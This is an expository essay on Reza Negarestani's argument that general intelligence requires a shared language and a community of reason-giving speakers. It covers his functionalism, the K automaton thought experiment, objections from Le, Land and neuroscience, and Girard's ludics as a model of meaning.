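# Reza Negarestani on language and sociality as conditions of general intelligence

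## What does Reza Negarestani mean by general intelligence?

Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, argues that general intelligence is possible only for agents who share a language and belong to a community whose members expect one another to give reasons for what they say and do. On this view, a system with no connection to such a community could not have general intelligence, however many tasks it performed well.

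Negarestani uses "general intelligence" for a quality of thought, whereas the phrase usually refers to breadth, meaning success at many different kinds of task. In his sense, a generally intelligent agent forms concepts, makes judgements, gives reasons for them and can revise the standards by which it judges. His thesis is therefore about what judging and reasoning are and the conditions under which anything could do them, not about how isolated machines will score on tests.

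Negarestani told Gironi, in *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, that he took a course in systems engineering in Iran because it looked closer to philosophy than medicine did. He learned philosophy largely outside the university. His first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), mixed theory with horror fiction. In a 2014 essay, *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, he defended a kind of rationalism. He argued that to be human is to take part in giving and asking for reasons, and that whoever does so takes on the task of revising what "human" means. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he extends that programme to the philosophy of mind and asks what it would take to construct a general intelligence. His main sources in the book are Kant and Hegel, whom he reads with the help of two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom.

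Comparing a colour sensor with a person helps show what Negarestani means by general intelligence. The sensor plays the word "red" through a loudspeaker whenever a red object passes, which a well-trained parrot could also be taught to do. The person also says "red" when red objects pass. The sensor may well be more accurate, but only the person knows that whatever is red is coloured and that nothing is red and green all over. Philosophers who follow Sellars and Brandom have long used such comparisons, and much of Negarestani's vocabulary describes this difference.

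### Behaviour, mind and intelligence

At the book's New York launch in November 2018, Negarestani explained his scheme to its editor, Robin Mackay. In the expanded transcript, they distinguish three levels. The lowest consists of intelligent behaviours, such as problem solving and pattern recognition. These are common in nature, and algorithms now reproduce many that people once thought uniquely human. The colour sensor and a program that finds its way through a maze both belong at this level.

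Negarestani ranks mind above such behaviours and calls it "the organ of structure". The idea comes from Kant, who held that the mind supplies the forms and concepts under which anything can appear as an object at all, with properties that a thinker could be right or wrong about. The sensor has only a voltage and a threshold, while the speaker can think of a bus that is red now, was red yesterday and will still be red after dark. As Negarestani tells it, Kant's view reversed that of earlier philosophers, who pictured the mind as a blank slate on which the world writes.

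The highest level is intelligence in the full sense, which is the ability to decide what to think and what to do with the capacities of mind, and to treat those capacities and their standards as open to change. A speaker exercises it in a small way when she notices that the existing colour words blur an important distinction and proposes better ones. For Negarestani, general intelligence includes both the structuring and the revising.

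*The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (Moynihan 2019) contrasts Negarestani with Nick Bostrom, whose definition of intelligence is familiar in discussions of AI risk. Bostrom defined intelligence as the capacity for instrumental reasoning, meaning skill at finding means to given ends. Negarestani thinks an agent that had this skill to an extreme degree but never examined its ends would lack something essential. According to *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le 2019), he concludes that machines with real conceptual abilities would hold ideals that reason could correct. An agent that can revise a goal may still decline to, or may revise it in a direction nobody else welcomes, so this conclusion offers limited reassurance.

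Negarestani argued in reply to Mackay that collecting behaviours is not enough to produce a mind, because no accumulation of learning algorithms yields criteria for appraising and correcting their outputs. If a thermometer, a shape detector and a maze solver were added to the colour sensor, the machine would do more, but the word "red" would still count neither for nor against any of its other outputs. He says what matters is how the processes combine. He also appeals to the holism of concepts, the idea that each concept has its content only through its links with others. Judging that something is blue, for example, implies that it is coloured and rules out its being red, white or black. An algorithm built for one job lacks these links between concepts.

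In a talk, *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, Negarestani calls the opposing view "hard parochialism". Its adherents think the gap between general intelligence and ordinary intelligent behaviour is quantitative, so engineers need only abstract enough basic abilities and combine them. He suspects they are looking for a single solution. He told Mackay that an engineer means different things by the hardness of a metal beam depending on whether the scale is the whole beam, its crystals or a few nanometres. "Mind" likewise covers functions at several levels, each with its own constraints, and we may learn little about the other levels from a model that works at one.

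This is a strong argument against treating general intelligence as a collection of unconnected skills. It is a weaker argument against a single large system that learns the connections itself, and Negarestani leaves room for such a system. He objects to adding skills together, but he thinks statistics and computation can capture conceptual behaviour, provided researchers use several levels of statistical description and several models of computation. He was also speaking in 2018 about algorithms for specific tasks, and whether his objection applies to language models is a separate question. His argument depends mainly on what he means by "integration", which the conversation with Mackay does little to define. Understanding what kind of integration he wants requires his account of what a mind does and the rules that govern it.

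### Mind is what it does

Negarestani is a functionalist, which means he defines a mind by what it does, whatever it is made of, much as one defines a clock by its keeping time, whether it contains gears or quartz. The book opens with this idea, in a passage that its publisher, Urbanomic, released as *It Is Only What It Does*.

He had defended the same position in a 2014 talk, *The revolution is back*, drawing on Alan Turing. Turing used the phrase "arguments from various disabilities" for claims that a machine could never have emotions, act with a purpose and so on. Negarestani calls people who make such claims "mind-preservationists". He argues that if they can say which activities make up a mind, they have the beginnings of a specification that someone could try to build, and if they cannot, they have no basis for saying that a machine could never perform those activities.

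The dilemma shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that every material can carry out the relevant activities. A full account of them might include some that only living tissue can carry out. Negarestani partly concedes this. Following the philosopher of science William Bechtel, he holds that the mind is special because it has the right kind of mechanisms. Le reports that, in the book, Negarestani attacks a "flat picture" of function so permissive that a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese could have a mind.

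Negarestani is a functionalist, meaning he thinks mind is what it does. He can therefore hold that a machine could be generally intelligent, but also that success at tasks does not settle whether one is, because two systems can match in output and differ in function. For example, a sensor and a speaker might produce the word "red" on the same occasions, and a test that scored only the words would give them the same mark. But the speaker can also go from "red" to "coloured", take back an earlier "green", or cite the colour of the light as her reason for braking. The sensor can do none of this, so the word plays a different role in each. Performance still counts as evidence, since asking the sensor what follows from "red" would reveal that it cannot answer.

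Negarestani applies the same reasoning to how far an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should resemble people. In an essay for the journal e-flux, he describes AGI as a machine with at least the complete set of human cognitive abilities, including deliberation and forming beliefs independently of current perception. The sensor, by contrast, stops responding as soon as the red object is gone. Negarestani argues that such a machine should share the functions that make human thought possible, though its physical make-up may differ completely. He also warns those who share this view that people describe their abilities from within a particular body, language and culture, and may mistake accidents of that position for requirements of intelligence. Copying human functions is therefore necessary but not enough, and has to be accompanied by ongoing criticism of the human model.

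### Norms and the space of reasons

Suppose an engineer adds a table to the sensor that makes the machine play "coloured" after "red" and blocks "green". The machine now makes the same transitions as the speaker. Does it have the concept?

Negarestani would say that the machine does not yet understand, because it has no norms of its own. A norm is a standard by which a move can be correct or incorrect, whatever the speaker happens to do or want. If a fault in the table makes the machine play "green" after "red", it has still operated as it was wired to, and the output is wrong only by the standard of the engineer, who wanted something else. A speaker who calls the same object red and green is wrong by a standard she herself recognises, and other people can help her see the mistake. For Negarestani, this ability to acknowledge a law, rather than merely conform to one, distinguishes understanding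 from "mere reliable responsiveness to stimuli".

Moynihan reads this as a point about what different sentences are for, not as a claim about some extra ingredient in the speaker's head. Descriptions report what happens, while sentences with "ought" assess it. Sentences with "ought" also cover cases that never arise, so no list of facts can replace them. A complete diagram of the speaker's brain might explain why she said "red" without showing whether she was right to say it. Negarestani wants science to pursue such explanations as far as they go, but he thinks it is a category mistake to expect them to account for what a thought is when we consider it as a move under rules.

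Sellars uses "the space of reasons" to mean the practice of justifying, challenging and correcting claims. The sensor's "red" and the speaker's "red" both have causes, but the speaker can also defend hers by saying that the light is good, she is looking straight at the object, and her eyes are normal. Negarestani describes this practice as a game without a referee, in which the players tolerate errors and must make the corrections themselves.

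On this basis he separates sapience, which is concept-using rational thought, from sentience, the capacity to sense and respond. A parrot is sentient, but saying "red" on cue does not show that it is sapient. He classes the alarm calls of social animals the same way. Because he draws the distinction by what a creature can do, not by what it is made of, he can allow that sapience grew out of sentience and that the two form a continuum. The drawback is that if there is no sharp break, and if sapience is partly a matter of responsibilities that an agent takes on, no single observation will settle a borderline case. One could imagine many machines between the sensor with its table and the speaker.

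Brandom gives the most exact description of what the speaker has and the sensor lacks. As an inferentialist, he holds that the meaning of a sentence lies in what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. When the speaker says "that's red", she undertakes a commitment. She is then also committed to "that's coloured", and she may not say "that's green" unless she withdraws the first claim. She may also have an entitlement, which is the right to make the claim. Good daylight and normal eyesight give her one. If a friend points out that a red lamp is shining on the object, she loses the entitlement, but the commitment stands until she withdraws it. Negarestani writes that a commitment with no such consequences is as good as an empty utterance, which fairly describes what the sensor's loudspeaker produces.

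Other people can also change what a speaker should say. Le illustrates Negarestani's view with someone who calls a thing red until a companion objects that the red has blue mixed into it. If she accepts the objection, she must call the thing purple instead, and different consequences follow from that claim. In this example, the speaker replaces one claim with another, but the rules stay the same. Negarestani also holds that the rules themselves can be revised. The old dispute over whether whales are fish would illustrate this better, because it changed what follows from calling something a fish.

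### Geist

Negarestani uses *Geist*, Hegel's word for mind or spirit, to mean mind that exists only among many interacting agents who share a language. His publisher's summary of *Intelligence and Spirit* calls this a "multi-agent conception of mind". It doesn't require a single mind above the individual agents. According to Urbanomic's excerpt, supposedly private experiences and thoughts have the structure of experiences and thoughts only because they belong to a shared space of norms. For example, when someone notices that a bus is red, the content of the thought depends on the public rules for "red", even if nothing is said aloud. Negarestani accepts the apparent circularity that agents sustain the shared space that makes them agents.

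He also borrows Hegel's description of language as the *Dasein* of Geist, its concrete existence. Urbanomic's *An Outside View of Ourselves as Experimental AGI*, the opening of the book's second chapter, explains this as the framework through which intelligence comes into contact with itself. A speaker can put her own judgement into words, examine it as she would any other claim, and find it mistaken. He discards much else in Hegel, and told Mackay that he cares nothing for Hegel's theology or for the idea that history is heading towards a predetermined end.

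One can accept the contrast between sensor and speaker but still doubt that general intelligence must be social, as Negarestani's notion of Geist implies. It seems that a solitary thinker might keep her own rules for "red" and correct her own mistakes without anyone else holding her to those rules. Negarestani replies with a thought experiment about K, a simple automaton that begins with little more than the sensor has. He argues that K cannot acquire the speaker's abilities on its own.

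## Why would general intelligence require a language and a community?

Negarestani argues by construction, starting with a machine that nobody would call generally intelligent, adding one capacity at a time, and asking what it still cannot do. He calls this a toy model. In his talk on the subject, he explained that such a model is simple enough to tinker with, which exposes assumptions that a fuller theory would hide. The machine is called K, short for Kanzi. According to Moynihan, the name honours a bonobo who learned to use artificial languages.

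### K on its own

K begins with sensors, a memory and a few built-in preferences, such as staying intact. Le describes K's first scene, which Negarestani borrows from the opening of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A monkey comes out from behind a bush, approaches a black monolith and makes a noise. K registers one fuzzy item emerging from behind another and moving towards a black pattern, then a sound.

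K can register where items are in relation to one another, and because it retains earlier impressions as new ones arrive, it can detect movement. It can also anticipate, so if grey items have damaged it before, it may back away from this one. Following Kant, Negarestani holds that even these simple abilities depend on an ordering of space and time, but he thinks K can have them without concepts.

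K has no concept of a monkey or of itself. In *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, a passage from the book's fifth chapter published by Urbanomic, Negarestani calls K's objects mere analogues of the objects we think about. They are neither objective, in the sense of being facts or common to several subjects, nor subjective, since K is not yet a subject in the full sense. When the monkey passes behind the monolith, K loses a signal. It may be disposed to expect the signal to return, but it cannot think that the monkey is still there.

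### How K becomes a CHILD

Negarestani next gives K a device for making sounds and places it with two other automata, S and M, who already speak a language. In Le's account, S makes a certain sound when the grey item moves behind the black pattern. At first K registers only noise. Then it begins to match the sound to its own awareness of the event, and so acquires what Negarestani calls "labelled meta-awarenesses", or awarenesses of its own awareness, each with a public label.

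The guardians also see things from positions other than K's. Suppose K reports that the grey item has gone, while M, on the far side of the monolith, reports that it is there. K can accept both reports only if it treats its own impression as how things look from where it stands. K thus learns to distinguish how things seem from how they are. It also comes to see itself as one point of view among several, and it can consider different possible causes of what it senses. As the corrections accumulate, K's picture of the world depends less and less on its own position.

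K is now what the American philosopher Jay Rosenberg called a CHILD, a "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree". Moynihan notes that the term covers both human infants and fledgling artificial agents. A CHILD still needs an education. The book supplies a curriculum, developing Alan Turing's idea of a machine that people would teach as they teach a child. The curriculum is meant to make K better at finding structure in the world and in its own thoughts and actions.

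K's language also has to improve. So far it has one label for each kind of situation, much as an animal has an alarm call. In Le's summary, such a call signals a predator but not which predator or where. To convey such details, K needs sounds it can recombine, which would also let it report that the grey item *was* there and is *now* beside the monolith. Finally, K has to learn what each claim implies and rules out. The speaker in the earlier example knows this about "red", but the colour sensor does not.

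### The argument in four premises

Without the story, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence requires concepts, because judging and giving reasons are ways of using them.
2. Concepts require norms of correct use. Anyone who has the concept of red can apply it wrongly.
3. A system entirely on its own cannot distinguish being right from seeming right to itself.
4. A shared language, in which others can challenge what the system says, supplies that distinction.

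Negarestani concludes that general intelligence requires a shared language and a community. Strictly, this follows only if premise 4 is strengthened to rule out any other source of the distinction. K's upbringing illustrates one route to concepts but doesn't show that it is the only one.

The first two premises follow largely from what Negarestani means by general intelligence, so the argument depends mainly on premise 3. The best-known precursor of that premise is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes a sign in his diary whenever a certain private sensation recurs. Only the man's own impression tells him whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that we cannot talk about "right" here.

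K seems better placed than the diarist, because events can show that its expectations are wrong. If K expects the monkey to come out on the left and it comes out on the right, the expectation has failed, with no community involved. Negarestani's best answer is that the failure does not determine what the mistake was. K may have misjudged the monkey's path or confused two monkeys. Or it may have expected grey things to come out on the left only *usually*, in which case it made no mistake. A guardian can separate these possibilities by asking "Was that the same monkey?" This answer is convincing for K as Negarestani describes it, but less so for a solitary machine that keeps records, compares several sensors and runs experiments to decide between rival explanations.

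Premise 4 faces two objections. A. J. Ayer replied to Wittgenstein in 1954 that asking other people does not remove the problem, since I must still recognise for myself what they have said. A whole community can also agree and be wrong. Negarestani responds to the second objection in the launch conversation, which he and Mackay published as *Reengineering Philosophy*. He says that no particular agent, whether an individual or a historical judge, determines the force of a concept. On this view, the community matters because its members can always raise a further challenge, and their agreement is not the final standard. But if what matters is a challenge from a viewpoint one does not control, it is no longer obvious that the challenge must come from a fellow speaker.

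### The sleight of hand

K learned to judge from S and M, who could already do so. Negarestani admits this at the start of chapter 6, in an excerpt released by Urbanomic. He calls it a "sleight of hand" because the experiment was supposed to explain how general intelligence comes about, but it assumed two agents who already had it.

One remedy is to replace S and M with two human speakers. Negarestani accepts this remedy, and it is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether people could raise a thinking machine. But the human guardians once had guardians too, and if every speaker needs earlier speakers, there could never have been a first one. Negarestani says the remedy misses the point because general intelligence comes about through language, so we must explain how language comes about. In the chapter 2 excerpt from Urbanomic, he says this means looking at both natural and social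 evolution.

His explanation can begin with automata that do not yet speak a language. According to Le, the book describes a group of them that merely make and reuse noises. By interacting repeatedly, they could settle on a small stock of distinct sounds. None of these sounds represents anything by itself, but like letters they can be combined into longer units, which can then take on uses. The automata would have the raw material of a language without anyone teaching them.

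This stops the regress for sounds, but it doesn't explain norms. Automata that settle on the same sounds share a habit, and a departure from a habit is only unusual. Concepts require some departures to count as mistakes. So at some point one automaton has to start treating another's noise as wrong, and the explanation can't assume that the automaton already has the concept of wrongness. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a largely admiring review, lists "How exactly do normative judgements emerge?" among the questions the book leaves open.

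The change might come by degrees. An animal that shoves another for feeding out of turn is doing something between registering an irregularity and judging it. Negarestani can accept intermediate steps like this, because he said in his talk that the structures of meaning evolved partly from simple causal dealings with the environment. But as Moynihan reports, he denies that sapience can be wholly reduced to sentience, so a history of such steps would not by itself explain what makes a noise wrong. He could reply that his premises state what general intelligence requires and don't depend on its history, just as one can state the rules of chess without knowing who invented it. With that reply he can keep the four premises, but he still hasn't answered the question he raised in chapter 6. His repair improves the explanation by removing its circularity, but the explanation remains incomplete.

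It also has an awkward consequence. If language can arise among automata without concepts, it could presumably arise among automata running on a single computer in a locked room. Whether that computer would count as isolated depends on what the conclusion means.

### Four readings of the conclusion

The claim that general intelligence requires a community can mean at least four things, and two cases help distinguish them. The first is a castaway who has spoken English all her life and now lives alone on an island. The second is a machine that engineers build in a sealed laboratory, switch on and never communicate with.

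| Reading | The castaway | The sealed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Formation: a community must bring the system into language | Qualifies, because she learned to speak among others | Does not qualify, however well it reasons |
| Answerability: having concepts consists in being answerable to others | Qualifies, because her words still have public rules | Depends on whether others must actually correct it or only be able to |
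| Continued participation: the exchange with others must go on | Stops qualifying when contact ends | Does not qualify |
| Internal community: several agents inside one machine are enough | Unaffected, since this reading concerns machines | Qualifies if it contains agents that can correct one another |

The formation reading of K's story is natural, but it fits badly with Negarestani's functionalism. Suppose the sealed machine happened to work exactly as the castaway's mind does. It would draw the same inferences, catch the same errors and accept correction if anyone offered it. If a mind is defined by what it does, the machine's lack of an upbringing should not matter in itself. A functionalist can still say that, in practice, such systems arise only through upbringing. Negarestani has since qualified even this claim. In *A Darkness unto Itself*, a short reply on the site of the magazine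 Triple Ampersand, he keeps the book's account as a criterion of rational agency but no longer thinks contemporary AI is likely to develop in the way the book describes.

His texts give most support to answerability. He told Mackay that someone is an agent only "by virtue of a deprivatized space", and in the 2025 essay he describes reasoning as a practice whose standards people can publicly criticise and revise. The castaway meets this condition. If she starts calling the left side of her raft "starboard", she is wrong because the rule for using that word still holds among people she may never see again.

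The sealed machine is a harder case. If answerability requires only that someone *could* understand and correct the machine, it may well qualify, and complete isolation is then no barrier to general intelligence. If someone must *actually* hold it to its claims, the machine could gain concepts as soon as a visitor began to argue with it, before anything inside it had changed. Negarestani could defend this odd-sounding result. A piece of wood becomes a chess king through its place in a game, with no change to the wood, and he thinks of concepts as moves in a game too. He would then have to say that a mind's functions include its relations to other minds, so the machine and the castaway were never functional duplicates.

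Continued participation is the least plausible requirement if it applies to each individual. It implies that the castaway stops being generally intelligent as soon as she is stranded, though she can still plan, count the days and change her mind about which plants are safe. Her reasoning might deteriorate over many years alone, but that is a more modest claim. Negarestani does write that rationality is "a practice before it is a property", and Mackay, summarising the book, said that intelligence trapped in a box "ceases to be". But Mackay was talking about intelligence that no longer expands, and the castaway can go on revising her ideas without company.

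There is also good support for allowing a community inside one machine. In his talk, Negarestani describes an AGI as an artificial agent "or an artificial multiagent system", and Moynihan reads the book as suggesting that human-level intelligence will probably be achieved only in a multi-agent system. K, S and M could all be programs on one computer, but they would have to differ enough to catch one another's errors. Three copies of K with the same memories would resemble Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. If the programs differed enough, a machine with no human contact could contain a community. The thesis would then rule out only a solitary agent, which makes it much weaker than it first appears and easier to believe.

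### Is the requirement a human prejudice?

Le, who is defending Nick Land, rejects the social and linguistic requirement on any reading. Land is the British philosopher who influenced Negarestani's first book, and he expects machine intelligence to leave human reasoning behind. Le grants that humans think by means of language and society but denies that all intelligence must, and he accuses Negarestani of treating one "parochial" case as the whole range of possible minds. In Le's view, a superior intelligence might have no use for giving and asking for reasons, which is slow and open to bias.

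Le's main example, taken from Land, is Bitcoin. Its software maintains a public ledger and rejects attempts to spend the same coin twice, so nobody has to debate which payments are genuine. Land says this produces "binding decisions without a referee", and Le takes it as evidence that a mechanism can separate the true from the false better than discussion can. Le also mentions connectionist models, in which complex behaviour arises from many simple linked units without explicit rules.

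Negarestani answers Le by name in the 2025 essay. He says Le replaces criteria with a mechanism and then treats objections to the mechanism as interference. Land's slogan is that an intelligence that improves itself will out-compete one that does not. Negarestani replies that even if this is true, "Out-compete is a selection predicate. It is not a justification." A winner may have won through luck or some trait unrelated to intelligence. He also criticises the last line of Le's article, "Only time will tell", as a reason for no longer needing reasons.

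The Bitcoin example supports Negarestani more than Le allows. The ledger determines which payments are valid under rules that people wrote. In 2017, after a long argument over how much data each block of transactions should hold, some users left and created a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. Both ledgers kept working, and neither could show which side had been right about the rules.

Negarestani's reply does not answer a more modest version of the objection. Le could say that there may be ways of telling truth from error that involve no language, without claiming that whatever wins is right. Negarestani needs the stronger version of premise 4 to exclude these. He instead offers something close to a definition: "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence." He writes that calling a system superintelligent when it cannot bind itself by norms is "coronation without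 jurisdiction". One can accept this and still fear a system that does not meet the definition but defeats everyone who does.

### Thought without language

A different challenge comes from neuroscience. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (*Nature*, 2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review the evidence and conclude that complex thought does not require language. In brain imaging studies, certain areas respond strongly when people understand or produce sentences, but respond little when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what someone else believes. People with severe aphasia have lost most of their ability to speak and understand speech, usually after a stroke. Some of them can still calculate, reason about causes and infer what others are thinking.

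This is strong evidence against the idea that we reason by talking silently to ourselves. Negarestani's argument does not need that idea, because it concerns how a thinker acquires concepts and what makes their use correct. Adults with aphasia resemble the castaway in that they learned to speak long before they fell ill. They also remain answerable to others. An examiner can mark a patient's written sum wrong, and the patient may see why and correct it. The evidence does count against the continued-participation reading if participation means exchanging sentences.

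People who never acquired a conventional language provide a better test. Deaf children whose hearing families do not sign often invent gestures, known as home sign. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues published a study of adults in Nicaragua who had grown up this way. They held jobs and used money, so they could think and plan. Yet when they had to match a set of more than three objects with another set of the same size, they often came close but got the number wrong. Living among people who counted had apparently not been enough to give them a reliable grasp of exact number, which most of us acquire along with a shared list of counting words. The result supports the formation reading for one kind of concept, but it gives much less support to the claim that no concepts could develop without a shared language.

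## How does Negarestani model meaning as interaction between speakers?

K's guardians could correct it because they already spoke a language, so Negarestani still has to explain what speaking a language consists in. In "Language as Interaction as Computation", chapter 7 of his book, he claims that sentences get their meaning from exchanges between speakers and that such an exchange is itself a kind of computation.

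### Two ideas of computation

A program that sorts names takes a list and returns it in alphabetical order. Its output depends only on that list, so anyone who knows the input can work out the output. A chess program's tenth move, by contrast, depends on nine replies that its opponent had not made when the game began.

Negarestani draws this contrast in "Revolution Backwards", his chapter in Pasquinelli's collection *Alleys of Your Mind* (2015). He associates the first kind of computation with Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who in the 1930s defined precisely which functions a step-by-step procedure can compute. A Turing machine, Turing's abstract computer, takes no input from its surroundings while it runs. Computer scientists such as Samson Abramsky and Peter Wegner have since proposed an interactive paradigm. They treat the exchange between processes as the computation, with each process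 changing its behaviour in response to the others.

Negarestani thinks language, like chess, is an interaction in which each participant responds to the other. On his account, a speaker who says "that's red" must be able to defend her claim, and the right defence depends on who is asking. A friend who suspects the lighting needs a different answer from a painter who wonders whether the shade is really orange. Negarestani therefore argues that a table of what supports the claim and what follows from it would miss much of its meaning. He calls the view of inference behind such a table monological.

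One can describe each party to a conversation as a function from everything said so far to the next remark, and an ordinary Turing machine could compute such a function. Negarestani writes that interaction is irreducible to sequential algorithms, which is true in the sense that one party's function does not determine a conversation until there is a second party. But this gives no reason to think that conversation needs a power ordinary computers lack. Negarestani himself says that machines could "in principle" generate even the meaning relations of language, and that denying this would make social practice as mysterious as the mind is in other people's accounts.

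### Where ludics enters

Negarestani uses ludics to describe such exchanges exactly. The French logician Jean-Yves Girard set out this theory in his paper *Locus Solum* (2001). It rebuilds logic from interaction alone, according to Vaux's *An introduction to ludics* (2011). The discussion of ludics takes up about a dozen of the book's nearly six hundred pages, according to Triple Ampersand's *Some Brief Notes on Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit* (2023). Just before this discussion, Negarestani introduces a toy "meaning-dispensing machine", in which two agents interact over a language and produce meanings in the form of proofs.

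Triple Ampersand's 2019 review calls the account of interaction and meaning the book's "most novel contribution", but in their launch conversation Negarestani and Mackay present interactive logic as one of several currently available resources for filling in the toy model. Someone who rejected ludics could still accept all four premises of the argument for a community, since none of them mentions it. Without ludics, however, Negarestani would lose his most detailed account of how meaning could arise among automata that start without a dictionary.

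### How ludics works

Logic textbooks usually begin with formulas, such as "A and B", and rules for proving them. Girard removes the formulas and keeps only the places where they stood. He calls each place a locus and gives it an address, which has no meaning of its own. An address ξ (the Greek letter xi) can have further addresses ξ0, ξ1 and so on under it, and ξ0 can have ξ00, ξ01 and so on, much as a chapter has sections and a section has paragraphs.

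A design is a player's strategy for interacting at these addresses. It alternates between positive and negative actions. In a positive action, the player chooses an address and a finite set of numbers, which opens one new address for each number. For example, choosing ξ with the set {0} opens ξ0. In a negative action, the player waits at an address for the other player to choose a set. Her design lists the sets she is ready for at that address and how she continues after each.

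A player can also stop by playing the daimon. Girard needs this move because a proof in ludics always faces a counter-proof. If one person tries to prove a claim and another tries to prove its negation, at most one can succeed, and the other needs a way to end the attempt. The daimon is an invalid rule of proof. Girard calls such rules paralogisms and writes that "who uses them loses". Designs are more general than proofs because they include failed attempts.

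An exchange between two designs follows three rules:

- If the player whose turn it is plays the daimon, the exchange converges.
- If she chooses a set that is on the other player's list for that address, the exchange goes on at the addresses she has opened, and it is his turn to act.
- If she chooses a set that is not on his list, the exchange diverges.

An exchange that never ends also diverges. When two designs converge, Girard calls them orthogonal.

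Lecomte and Quatrini, in *Ludics and Its Applications to Natural Language Semantics* (2009), apply this to conversation. They treat a question or an assertion as a positive action. The listener's negative action is to record what the speaker has said and plan a reply. An assertion is therefore paired with the listener's readiness to deal with it. Most formal accounts of dialogue instead set one speaker's assertions against another's. Lecomte and Quatrini link their approach to the linguist Oswald Ducrot's view that an utterance gets its value by alluding to something the other speaker might say.

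### A worked dialogue

The letters D and E stand for two speakers and also for their designs. D says that a passing bus is red. E asks whether the light is good enough to tell. D has an answer ready, that it is broad daylight, and E accepts it. The table below shows this exchange in ludics, with an alternative challenge in the last row.

| Move | What the other player needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
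| D chooses ξ with {0}, opening ξ0 | E must have {0} on his list at ξ, and does | Goes on |
| E chooses ξ0 with {1}, opening ξ01 | D must have {1} on her list at ξ0, and does | Goes on |
| D chooses ξ01 with the empty set, opening nothing | E must have the empty set on his list at ξ01, and does | Goes on |
| E plays the daimon | Nothing | Converges |
| Alternative to {1}: E chooses ξ0 with {2} | D must have {2} on her list at ξ0, and does not | Diverges |

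D opens no new address at ξ01 because she states the daylight as a plain fact. In the alternative exchange, E asks what makes the bus red rather than orange. D has never considered this and has no reply, so the exchange breaks off. Neither player has given up, so D has not lost.

*Ludics, dialogue and inferentialism* (Lecomte 2013) gives an everyday example of divergence. Someone asks whether your sister is a teacher, but you have no sister, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a suitable answer. Lecomte points out that the speakers can repair this by changing their designs. The questioner can first ask whether you have a sister, and that exchange will converge. D could likewise prepare a reply to {2} before she next talks about buses.

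Without a dictionary, one can find out what D has claimed by seeing which challenges she can meet. Suppose a third speaker, F, has the same design as D but can also answer {2}, perhaps by saying that the bus has no yellow in it. F and D use the same sentence, and E would notice no difference if he asked only about the light, but he would if he asked about orange. Girard's separation theorem proves that all differences between designs are of this sort, because two designs that converge with exactly the same counter-designs are the same design.

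Girard then constructs something that can play the part of a proposition. Collect every counter-design that converges with D, and call this set D⊥. Next collect every design that converges with all the members of D⊥, and call this set D⊥⊥. It contains D. It also contains F, since a spare reply does no harm, and any design that plays the daimon where D would have answered, since that too counts as converging. But it excludes a speaker who calls the bus red and has no reply to {1}, because E's question about the light is in D⊥ and she diverges from it. Repeating the procedure on D⊥⊥ adds nothing new. Girard calls a set of designs B a behaviour when it has this property:

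B = B⊥⊥

Lecomte suggests treating a behaviour as a proposition and its designs as possible justifications. One proposition entails another when every design in the first behaviour is also in the second. In ordinary game semantics, a related approach, a logician first defines a game for each kind of sentence and then looks for strategies. Girard starts with the strategies and derives the kinds of sentence from how the strategies interact. This order suits Negarestani because his automata must develop a language without starting with one.

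The method extends to sentences with more structure. In *Ludique* (2009), Lecomte explains the meaning of "every linguist speaks an African language" by a dialogue that could follow it. An opponent can either accept the claim or pick a linguist. If he picks one, the person who made the claim must name an African language that this linguist speaks. If she had to name the language first, she would be defending the stronger claim that all linguists speak the same one. The order of the moves therefore separates two readings of the sentence. The speakers eventually reach claims such as that a particular linguist speaks Swahili. Lecomte calls these facts, and the speakers know them from outside the dialogue.

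### Converging without being right

D's design contains no daimon, so whenever an exchange with her converges, the other player must have given up, and she wins by the rules of Girard's game. A man beside her might say that the same bus is green and, when asked about the light, also answer that it is broad daylight. His design has the same shape as hers, so he too wins every exchange that converges, even though the bus is red.

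The example shows a limit on how far ludics can explain content. Ludics can distinguish D from F by the challenges they can meet, but nothing at ξ concerns colour until someone says which remarks the moves stand for. If the two speakers had more replies prepared, their designs might differ, since red and green things do not have all the same properties, but the words would still have to connect with what people see. Negarestani gives K sensors and guardians for this purpose, so the gap is in ludics and not necessarily in his whole account.

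Truth is harder to define in ludics. Lecomte proposes that a statement is true if all interactions over it, with a potentially infinite number of participants, end with the other party playing the daimon. If we apply this test literally, no assertion passes. E could adopt a design with an empty list at ξ, so that he is not ready for anything D might say there, and their interaction would diverge however good D's evidence was. We would want to exclude such a participant as unreasonable, but ludics has no account of which participants are reasonable.

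Divergence raises the same difficulty. D has no reply when E asks what makes the bus red and not orange, and she would have none if he asked whether its redness was heavier than a Tuesday. Both exchanges diverge in the same way, but a teacher would blame D for the first failure and E for the second. A norm has to distinguish these cases, because it determines which challenges a speaker ought to be able to meet.

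Someone defending Negarestani could look for norms in behaviours, but the mathematics does not determine which behaviour a speaker should belong to. D⊥⊥ excludes the speaker who cannot answer a question about the light, and in that sense it sets a standard that she fails to meet. But she also belongs to a behaviour of her own, because every design converges with all the counter-designs that converge with it. She has therefore made a mistake only if she was supposed to belong to D's behaviour.

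Programs also converge without having to give each other reasons. According to *Ludics with repetitions*, Kazushige Terui used designs to describe automata, here simple machines that read symbols and accept or reject them. Such a design converges with exactly the inputs that the automaton accepts. A program that checks whether brackets match therefore converges with a well-formed line of brackets without either justifying anything to the other.

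One of Negarestani's headings, "Enter the Copycat", recalls a strategy that illustrates the point. A person who knows nothing about chess plays two grandmasters at once, taking white on one board and black on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. She cannot lose both games. All her moves are a grandmaster's, but she could not give a reason for any of them. Girard's version of this strategy is an infinite design called the Fax, which repeats at one address whatever happens at another.

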